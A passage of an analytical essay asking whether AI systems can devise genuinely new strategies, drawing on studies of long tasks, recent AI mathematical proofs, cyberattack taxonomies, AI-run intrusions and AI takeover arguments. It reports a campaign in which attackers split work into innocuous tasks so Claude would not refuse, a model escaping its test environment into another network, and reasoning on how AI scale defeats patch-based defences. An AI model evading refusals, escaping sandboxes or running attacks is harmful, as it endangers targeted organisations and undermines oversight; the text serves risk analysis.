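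Two checks support their explanation. The main model's code for long tasks closely resembled code from its successful practice runs. On a task where the researchers could score individual calls, calls were about as accurate in the long version as in the short one.

But a harness alone was not enough. With another harness, Pi, the model could also hand work to copies of itself. On some tasks, though, it learned methods that worked on short texts but failed on longer ones, such as writing out long intermediate lists itself.

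### How errors add up

Even if every step is familiar, a long task gives a model many chances to fail. If a model is 99 percent reliable at each step and can't recover from errors, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 950.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no one catches them. Suppose a check after each step catches 95 percent of errors, never rejects correct work, and lets the model try again. The chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to about 95 percent. Such a check is easy to set up when a program can test the result, but it cannot help if the step cannot be undone.

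Having a model reconsider its own answer is a less dependable check. Sun and colleagues studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025. In about 38 percent of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had found the right answer and then changed it.

Models can also fail at long tasks for reasons other than errors in individual steps. On one type of problem, DeepSeek-R1 failed because it guessed instead of doing the necessary calculations. Calculation fell from about 65 percent of its reasoning at the easiest level to below 40 percent at the hardest, while the calculations it did carry out became more accurate.

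Independent errors also don't fully explain the results of Zhang and colleagues' last experiment. The researchers took 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time and chained them in random groups of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If errors were independent, the model would have completed at least 0.975^4, or about 90 percent, of the chains, but it completed only 55 percent.

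By default, the model worked through all four tasks in one growing record, so the later tasks no longer looked like those it had practised. A hint to start over for each task lowered the figure to 47 percent. Training the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself raised the figure to 77.5 percent, still below 90 percent.

He and colleagues give a formula that covers this kind of gap. If ε is a model's error rate on single practice steps, then

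the chance of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × ε.

For each situation that can arise in a correct run, we divide the average number of times it arises per run by its share of the practice steps. *C* is the largest result. For a task with *T* steps, *C* is at least *T*, and it equals *T* only if situations arise in the same proportions in the practice steps as in correct runs.

Suppose a model gets 99 percent of practice steps right, and all its errors fall on one kind of step that makes up 1 percent of practice. If every ten-step task contains that kind of step once, then *C* is 1/0.01 = 100, and the formula allows a failure rate of 100 percent. The model fails every task, although multiplying 0.99 by itself ten times would predict about 90 percent success. Accuracy on separate steps can therefore be very misleading if the whole task includes situations that were rare in practice.

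Single-step practice may miss some situations entirely, particularly when parts of a task interact. In He and colleagues' hardest test, the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. After practice on single steps alone, it was nearly perfect on those steps, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to almost zero as the tasks got longer. Practice on whole tasks helped substantially, though accuracy still fell sharply with length.

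Some wedding planning tasks are easy to divide among separate copies of a model. For example, a copy can tell whether one guest is vegetarian without reading the other guests' letters. A seating plan is harder to divide, because moving one guest away from a former spouse may create another bad pairing. Each copy could arrange one table well and the overall plan could still be bad.

### When choosing the split is the new step

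Somebody also has to decide how to divide the task, and that decision can be the unfamiliar part. In Countdown, for example, one can make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 by writing 8/(3 − 8/3). A solver writing from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before working out the divisor.

Park and colleagues found such shapes hard for small models. When their smallest model divided one number by a combination of the other three, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when it divided one pair of numbers by another pair. Both shapes have the same number of steps, so the difference came from how the steps depend on each other. The gap was smaller in their largest model, which was right 80 percent of the time on the first shape and 91 percent on the second.

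Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty on a larger scale with eight harder sets of tasks, which did not clearly share a structure with the practice tasks. Reinforcement learning on the short tasks raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger open model, only from 46.1 to 48.5.

They then asked Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, to propose a way to split each set of tasks and to build easier practice problems that could be split the same way. After Qwen3.8-27B imitated solutions that followed those proposals, its average rose to 58.5. It could carry out splits that it had not found by itself, just as people in Gick and Holyoak's experiment could use the general's solution once somebody pointed it out.

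The decisive step came from outside the smaller model, as a sceptic can fairly say, but another model, Opus 5.5, supplied it. Opus 5.5 saw separate examples of each kind of task and records of earlier attempts. With that help, it proposed workable ways to divide tasks that the smaller model had failed to learn in its own training.

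## Have AI systems found new strategies in mathematics?

Choosing how to approach a problem is a large part of research mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and mathematicians publicly discussed which parts of each solution they already knew. Those discussions are better evidence about the strongest systems than the results of Sun and colleagues, whose small model rarely changed its strategy.

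### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how to place dots on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form eight such pairs in a line and twelve in a three-by-three grid.

In a large square grid with dots one unit apart, each dot away from the edge has four neighbours one unit away, which makes about two unit-distance pairs per dot. If the grid is made finer, so that one unit equals √65 grid steps, each of these dots has 16 neighbours at that distance, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. That makes about eight pairs per dot. Erdős chose the spacing so that many sums of two squares would give the same distance, and he conjectured that no other arrangement could do much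 better. In the best arrangement of *n* dots, the number of pairs per dot would grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.01.

In May 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Its researchers had asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and a counterexample. The model built a highly symmetric grid in a higher-dimensional space and mapped it down to the plane, where more pairs of points ended up one unit apart. As Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) explains, the ideas came from algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics.

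Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had made little progress because they believed Erdős. In her view, the experts who assembled to study the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She also said the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited.

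Wood may well be right, but the experts had the tools for a long time and did not use them here. Gick and Holyoak's participants had the same difficulty with the story of the general, but the model did not need a hint. It also persisted with a long, tedious construction that showed little early promise. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to a commentary that OpenAI requested, saw this persistence as an advantage AI systems have over mathematicians.

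Whether this was a new strategy depends on the level of description. Sellke, a mathematician, told Scientific American that the construction was "totally different" from the square grid. At a coarser level, both methods use number theory to choose a regular grid in which many distances are equal. But going through a higher-dimensional space and back is a different kind of step, so the strategy is new compared with earlier work on this problem, even though its tools were familiar elsewhere. It is harder to know how the model arrived at the construction, because outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

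### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts it, the hypothesis tells us that the primes never stray too far from their expected pattern. The exact statement concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

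Zeros with larger real parts would allow larger errors in the best simple formula for the number of primes up to *x*. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most about *x*^θ, ignoring factors that grow slowly. For *x* = 10^16, the Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to around 10^8. Before last autumn, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, which would allow errors almost as large as *x*.

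On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) dates the proof to 30 September and lists a second OpenAI proof with the weaker limit of 11/12. A limit of 7/8 keeps the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10^16 to around 10^14.

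According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof of the hypothesis to need new concepts, but the AI's proof relied only on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies in part on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł developed.

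His description supports the view that AI recombines what people already know, but the experts had been wrong about what the problem required. If even specialists can't tell which problems need a new concept, knowing that a model only recombines old ones doesn't help much to predict where it will fail.

### Equations of fluid flow

A famous problem can also be solved with a strategy specialists already had. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys these equations can break down after a finite time, called blowup.

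In September, Tao (2026) described a proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof had significant AI input. It extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who repeatedly added small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The more slowly varying parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates the flow, and then the next set can be added. Earlier versions of this approach needed a force that was not perfectly smooth.

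Two months later Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the proof follows "one of the expected paths". A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

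Specialists therefore had a workable strategy but had not managed to carry it out. A result can go far beyond anything on record without using a new strategy. To produce such a result, a model mainly needs to be able to execute the steps, and the lack of a precedent is only weak evidence of whether it can.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no readable paper. The next day the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed that the proof passed their checks.

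Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, who dealt with a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions *N* to an equation. One constructs a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at every solution, with multiplicity *m*, meaning that each zero counts *m* times. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros counted this way, so

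*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

Making the polynomial's derivatives vanish at the solutions as well raises the multiplicity, which gives a better bound if the degree does not rise too fast. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, which makes the method hard to transfer to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Claude suggested handling the primes up to *X* with a chain of about √*X* lifts, or roughly a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. If he is right, they were using an old tool for an unfamiliar purpose and at an unfamiliar length.

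Most of the other ingredients seem to be known. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The chains of theta lifts are part of the hard estimate.

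It is less clear how to divide the credit for the strategy. One starting point was an argument in OpenAI's October results that Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He says he then guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about an expert working with a model than about a model alone. Alpöge is also describing his own employer's product, and he admits he does not yet fully understand the parts in which Claude was the expert.

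Mathematicians have not had time to settle how original the proof is. By 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that still leaves out the key arithmetic bound. The computer checks leave no doubt that the theorem is true, but people have yet to explain in ordinary mathematical terms the part of the proof most likely to contain something new.

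### Known techniques, newly applied

The August essay on Schneier on Security argues that AI's mathematical results fall into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove. Its main example is the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge had disproved with Claude in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among many possibilities. Other results, in which the essay includes the unit distance result, apply known techniques that experts on the problem did not know or had not thought to use.

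On this view, AI is good at searching and recombining ideas but weak at building new theory, and it had not yet created a substantial conceptual framework to solve a problem. The essay still counts choosing a promising direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. It also predicts that AI will eventually build new theory, probably fairly soon.

If using old tools meant that the model did nothing new, the same would be true of most mathematicians, because a typical paper uses established methods on a problem where nobody had made them work. Scientific American reported that the unit distance result would have merited publication in a top journal if people had produced it without AI. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said that the model had used highly non-trivial mathematics by humans, but that nobody credits a human with the solution itself,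 and rightly so.

This reply supports the value of recombination, but it does not show that AI can create a framework on which later work depends. The sceptic can still claim that AI cannot do this. But the argument from lack of precedent then works only if the sceptic also assumes that a takeover or a very large attack would require a new framework rather than a new use of familiar methods.

The dates of these judgements matter. Bubeck and Wood were speaking in May, when Scientific American also wrote that language models still could not produce groundbreaking ideas. The essay on Schneier's site appeared before all the October and November results. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof came about three months later. Mowshowitz (2026),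 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement, though many of them may not have updated their forecasts often.

Dunn's and Tao's comments, which came with the autumn results, partly support the August view. The quasi-Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs fit it well. The Riemann proof might not, depending on whether the long chains of lifts are a clever device or the beginning of a theory that others can use.

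*Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes a way to make such judgements less dependent on opinion. A proof step counts as non-trivial if a search program with a fixed budget could not recover it from a library of known results and the earlier steps. The test has a clear level of description, but its result depends on the library and the budget, and a long step is not necessarily a deep one. The researchers applied it to Claude's August proof that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. They could not rerun Claude in the required way, so they had to assign the values from the finished Lean proof.

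### Plans that nobody can check cheaply

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof works, which it can't do for most real-world plans. Yates points out that mathematicians usually take months to check an important proof. The checks of the Riemann proof, however, took about a day. Rubinstein reports that six checking programs accepted the shortened version after five hours.

A low success rate is tolerable when a reliable checker can test every attempt. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts works is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 percent, and the checker will identify any that work.

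Now suppose the attempts are moves against an opponent, and after each failure there is a 20 percent chance that the opponent notices and ends the whole effort. The chance of ever succeeding is

0.001/(1 − 0.999 × 0.8), or about 0.5 percent,

however many attempts the planner is willing to make. Even this is generous, because it assumes that an opponent who stays in the game learns nothing from the failures.

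The planner could draw up thousands of plans in private and carry out only the most promising one, but a person or a program has to choose it. If 1 plan in 1,000 would work, and the screening accepts every good plan and 5 percent of the bad ones, only about 2 percent of the accepted plans would work. A simulation can do the screening, but its results are only as good as its model of how the opponent will react.

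Failure also has different consequences in mathematics than in an attack. Anthropic says that Claude's August result on the zeros was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The failed attempt produced a new theorem and left the hypothesis as hard as before. A failed attack can leave evidence that helps the defenders, and it may prompt them to close the route it used.

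We cannot tell from the published proofs how often a model's first idea is good, which matters most when there may be only one chance. Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but one prompt can start a long search with many abandoned ideas. Companies also announce their successes more readily than their failures.

Parts of a plan against opponents, though, may be as easy to check as a proof. An attacker can test software on a private copy of the target, and a mathematical attack on an encryption or signature scheme, such as the one Claude found on HAWK in July, needs no contact with a victim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he includes improving AI itself.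 He predicts what AI will do well by whether success can be tested, not by whether the task has a precedent.

A proof checker can reject a faulty step, but it can't be used to decide which unfinished approach deserves another month. The work on the Riemann hypothesis ran from early October to mid-November, and Alpöge and Claude had to judge which ideas were promising long before they had a complete proof to check. A planner facing an opponent needs the same kind of judgement. A human expert supplied some of that judgement in the Riemann case, while in the unit distance case the model chose its own approach after people had chosen the question.

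## Is a large attack new in strategy or only in detail?

People who defend computer networks need to know which past attacks a new one resembles, so they have had to choose levels at which to describe attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It describes attacks at three main levels. A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as getting into a network. A technique is a general way to achieve that purpose, such as sending a deceptive message. A procedure is what one group of attackers did in a particular case, such as emailing a company's staff a false delivery notice.

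The catalogue has about fifteen tactics, some two hundred techniques and an unlimited number of procedures. An attack that uses a newly written phishing email is a new procedure for an old technique. Tactics rarely change. MITRE added two in 2020, gathering information about a target and acquiring resources, but attackers had long been doing both.

None of these levels quite corresponds to strategy. Whether a plan's strategy is new also depends on how its steps rely on each other, which a list of techniques doesn't show. MITRE's related project Attack Flow diagrams which steps make later ones possible.

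MITRE also runs two catalogues of the flaws that attackers exploit. CVE lists single flaws, each in a particular product. CWE lists types of weakness, such as a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it. CVE has more than 300,000 entries and CWE roughly a thousand, or about 300 flaws for each type. CWE does gain new types, such as a 2024 entry for programs that let untrusted text change the instructions given to a language model, but even that one is listed under command injection, a much older type in which a program runs input as a command.

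### How many new flaws are variants of old ones?

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix for it, so every zero-day is new in the CVE sense. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, published yearly reviews of the ones attackers had used. Maddie Stone, who wrote the reviews of 2020 to 2022, found that many were closely related to flaws already publicly known.

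Of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020, 6 were closely related to earlier flaws. In 2021 researchers detected 58, and Stone considered only two of them novel, one for its technical sophistication and the other for the kind of flaw it used to escape a protected environment. For 2022 she counted 17 of 41 zero-days as variants of earlier flaws. One common cause was an incomplete repair, in which the maker blocked the reported route but left the underlying mistake in place, and attackers found another route to it.

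These shares count only flaws that resemble a specific earlier flaw. A higher share have a precedent when flaws are grouped by type of weakness (CWE). In 2021, for instance, 39 of the 58 flaws involved memory corruption, a family of weaknesses that attackers have exploited since at least the 1980s.

The figures may understate how much is new, because defenders are more likely to detect an attack that resembles one they know. The figures also describe human attackers, who have no reason to invent a new method while old ones work. The small number of new methods on record is therefore weak evidence that new methods are hard to find.

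### Four attacks, level by level

The same levels apply to whole attacks. Three of the cases in the table involve AI: an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and an attack on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages. The fourth is the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Case | Purpose of the steps | Kinds of step | How the steps fit together | Details |
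|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Old | Old | Mostly old | New |
| Zero Energy test | Old | Possibly some new | New for this network | New |
| Attack on HAWK | Old | Mostly old | A known idea, with a missing piece supplied | New |
| 11 September 2001 | Old | One new | New | New |

The first and last columns are the same for every case and therefore settle nothing. The two in between take some judgement.

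### The espionage campaign

Anthropic believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in September 2025 to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The consulting firm Booz Allen's report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the campaign as the moment when AI went from assisting hackers to acting as the operator.

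That was a large change in who does the work, but the methods were familiar. The attackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and the stages were much the same as in intrusions by people: study the target, get in, obtain passwords, move to other machines and collect data.

People also supplied the strategy. They chose the targets and split the work into small tasks that looked like routine security testing, partly so that the model would not refuse. Much as with Zhang and colleagues' harness, each task was familiar to the model even if the campaign as a whole had no precedent. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out most of an attack, but poor evidence that it can devise one. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

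Most of the real attacks since then look similar. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, and most of the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

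An incident that July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went further. Booz Allen says a model discovered new vulnerabilities by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. A new vulnerability is new at the CVE level but may belong to an old CWE type.

### A network with no planted route

The best evidence that a model can devise an attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on simulated networks. One of its earlier tests was a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, where the designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

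AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find a way through that nobody had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

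The models had no internet access, and nobody had used the network for a test before, so they could not have looked up or memorised a route. The route was therefore unprecedented, but the attack still worked reliably. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78 percent, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. All three models had presumably learned from much the same public writing on security, so it is hard to attribute the older model's failure to a lack of precedents.

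Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts that AISI said the two successful models carried out "original and experimental security research". The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools instead of only applying known techniques, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results to support that rating for both models.

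Original research can have an ordinary result, though. A person may spend weeks testing hypotheses and writing tools and then find another memory error of a well-known type. The models clearly found their own way through the network, but a new route can consist entirely of kinds of steps that attackers have used before. OpenAI's threshold would be easier to apply if it specified the level at which a strategy has to be novel.

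The test also had no security team watching the network, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges rated "Elite".

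### Was the idea behind the HAWK attack new?

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. The problem is to find the rotation or reflection that turns one given grid into another.

An automorphism is a movement that leaves a grid looking exactly as it did before, such as turning an endless square grid by 90 degrees around one of its points. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack on HAWK would be possible if someone could efficiently find a nontrivial automorphism, but they had not established whether this could be done. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found one.

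For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected number of operations to recover a key from about 2^64 to about 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

The model therefore adapted an existing strategy. The outline already existed as a conditional statement ("if such a symmetry can be found, the scheme is weaker"), and the model showed that the condition held. The cryptographer Matthew Green says in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. He finds this especially concerning because it makes cryptography a promising field for AI.

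An adapted idea can still be hard to find. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which the model found in about 60 hours. One of the several copies Anthropic ran together rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The person directing them was not an expert on lattices and mainly gave advice on managing the project. Under patent law, a combination of known elements can still count as inventive if it was not obvious to specialists, and this one evidently was not.

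In a second project, Anthropic asked the model to improve the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model at first declined, writing that there was nothing easy to find because researchers had studied AES more than any other cipher of its kind. This is close to the argument from lack of precedent. A researcher repeatedly told it to look for something hard and new, and within days it had found an attack between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to use and does not threaten the full cipher. But if the researcher had accepted the first answer, the model would have appeared unable to find this attack.

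### The attacks of 11 September 2001

In September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into buildings, killing nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2004 that most elements of the plan had precedents. Hijackings were decades old, and suicide attacks had become a principal tactic of terrorists in the Middle East. Al-Qaeda had bombed two US embassies almost simultaneously in 1998 and used a boat for a suicide attack on a warship in 2000.

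People had even considered the combination. The Commission notes that the Algerian group that hijacked a French airliner in 1994 may have intended to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man who had plotted to bomb airliners told Philippine police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

The combination nevertheless changed how the steps depended on each other. In a traditional hijacking, the hijackers hold passengers to exchange them for something. US airlines expected hijackers to negotiate, so they trained crews to cooperate and get the plane on the ground. The 2001 hijackers had nothing to negotiate, so cooperation, which had protected passengers in earlier hijackings, now helped the attackers. This made the plan new at the level of strategy, but it was not new if described more coarsely as driving a vehicle into a building to destroy it, since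 truck bombers had already done that.

The Commission also identified an unprecedented step. It thought that if intelligence analysts had examined the idea from the attackers' side, they would soon have noticed that it required someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorists had never had such a person. But people could learn to fly a large jet, as thousands of pilots already had. A sceptic who finds an unfamiliar step in a plan therefore still has to show that the attacker could not acquire the ability to carry it out.

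### Is scale a kind of novelty?

These comparisons leave out the size of an attack, even though people call attacks unprecedented because of their size. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Although the attack was exceptionally large, its steps were familiar. Programs that copy themselves from machine to machine had existed since the 1980s, as had programs that demand a ransom, and two months earlier Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

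A larger attack has only surface novelty if the attacker just repeats the same steps more often. It becomes strategy-level novelty when the larger size changes the steps or how they depend on each other, as with the wedding for 2,000 guests.

This can happen when many attacks take place at once. Suppose 1,000 companies share a weakness, an attacker can break into one company a day, and defenders repair the weakness everywhere 30 days after the first break-in. The attacker reaches about 30 companies. A thousand copies of a model working at once could reach all 1,000 on the first day. Each break-in is the same as before, but the first victim's warning comes too late to protect the others. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will change the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers, but not their goals. In this example, greater speed and scale are enough to defeat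 a defence that relies on repairing the weakness before most companies are attacked.

Effects can also change abruptly with size. Suppose a supermarket chain has ten warehouses, each of which can handle 100 truckloads a day and normally handles 80. If one closes, the other nine have room for 180 more truckloads, which is more than enough for the 80 that need a new place. If three close on the same day, 240 truckloads need a new place but the remaining seven warehouses have room for only 140, so shelves would go empty. The same three closures would be only a nuisance if they happened one at a time over a year.

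Extending the trend from records of single closures would not reveal this threshold, though a person who knew the capacities could work it out from the arithmetic above. As with King and Zeng's curves, two models of the supply chain could make the same prediction for one closure and different predictions for three. The sceptic is therefore right that an attacker who needs a particular result at an unprecedented scale has to do some counterfactual simulation. An attacker who only wants to do a lot of damage can predict the result less exactly. WannaCry's makers apparently predicted it badly, since a security researcher found a way to stop most of the spread within hours and the ransom payments came to only about $140,000.

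*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Horne said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. If he is right, the argument from lack of precedent gives little reassurance about very large attacks, because they could consist of a huge number of ordinary ones.

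### Surprise and novelty

How much a large attack surprises its defenders depends on what they expected, so their surprise doesn't show that the attack was new relative to what the attackers had learned. The 9/11 Commission called the attacks "a shock, but they should not have come as a surprise", because there had been years of warnings about the group behind them. It blamed the failure to prevent them partly on officials' lack of imagination.

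Defenders can also be surprised by the timing of something they expected. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI, whose chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had built the network because it expected models to improve. It misjudged the timing, so its surprise doesn't show whether the models' methods were new.

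HAWK is nearly the opposite case. The attack required a new discovery, but a public competition for new standards is meant to expose such weaknesses, and other candidates had already failed in earlier rounds of standard-setting. So Anthropic described the attack as an expected kind of result.

A plan can still depend partly on surprise. On the fourth plane hijacked on September 11, 2001, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the hijackers crashed the plane in a field in Pennsylvania. The same plan had succeeded less than an hour earlier against people who did not know about it. An attacker may therefore have to predict what the defenders expect, even if every step of the plan is familiar.

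Whether an attack surprised defenders is some evidence of what a model could have learned. A language model learns mostly from text that defenders could also have read, though its developer may have removed material about attacks. If an attack surprises well-read defenders because nobody had described anything like it, the model probably had no description to learn from either. If descriptions existed but officials failed to act on them, as in 2001, a model trained on the same documents could have learned most of the plan's elements.

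## Is an AI takeover new in strategy or only in detail?

The lack of precedent is most striking for an AI takeover. Even the largest attacks resembled earlier ones in most respects, but nobody has ever controlled all of humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this fact in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that one kind of AI is probably safe.

An imitation learner is a model that learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person on both counts. An advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, so it would very likely not do this.

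The argument from lack of precedent is that a model could not take over. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator would not take over, and that better training makes an imitator safer because it makes the imitation closer.

Cohen and Hutter come closer to the sceptic's position when they discuss fiction. Some people worry that a model continuing a story in which a superintelligent AI is about to take over the world would act the story out. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world. An author can describe the strategy in general terms, but the plan in the story would not work even if somebody connected the character's actions to the internet. If they are right, the training data contain many precedents for a takeover described in general terms, but none described in steps that somebody could carry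 out.

### What people have never had the chance to do

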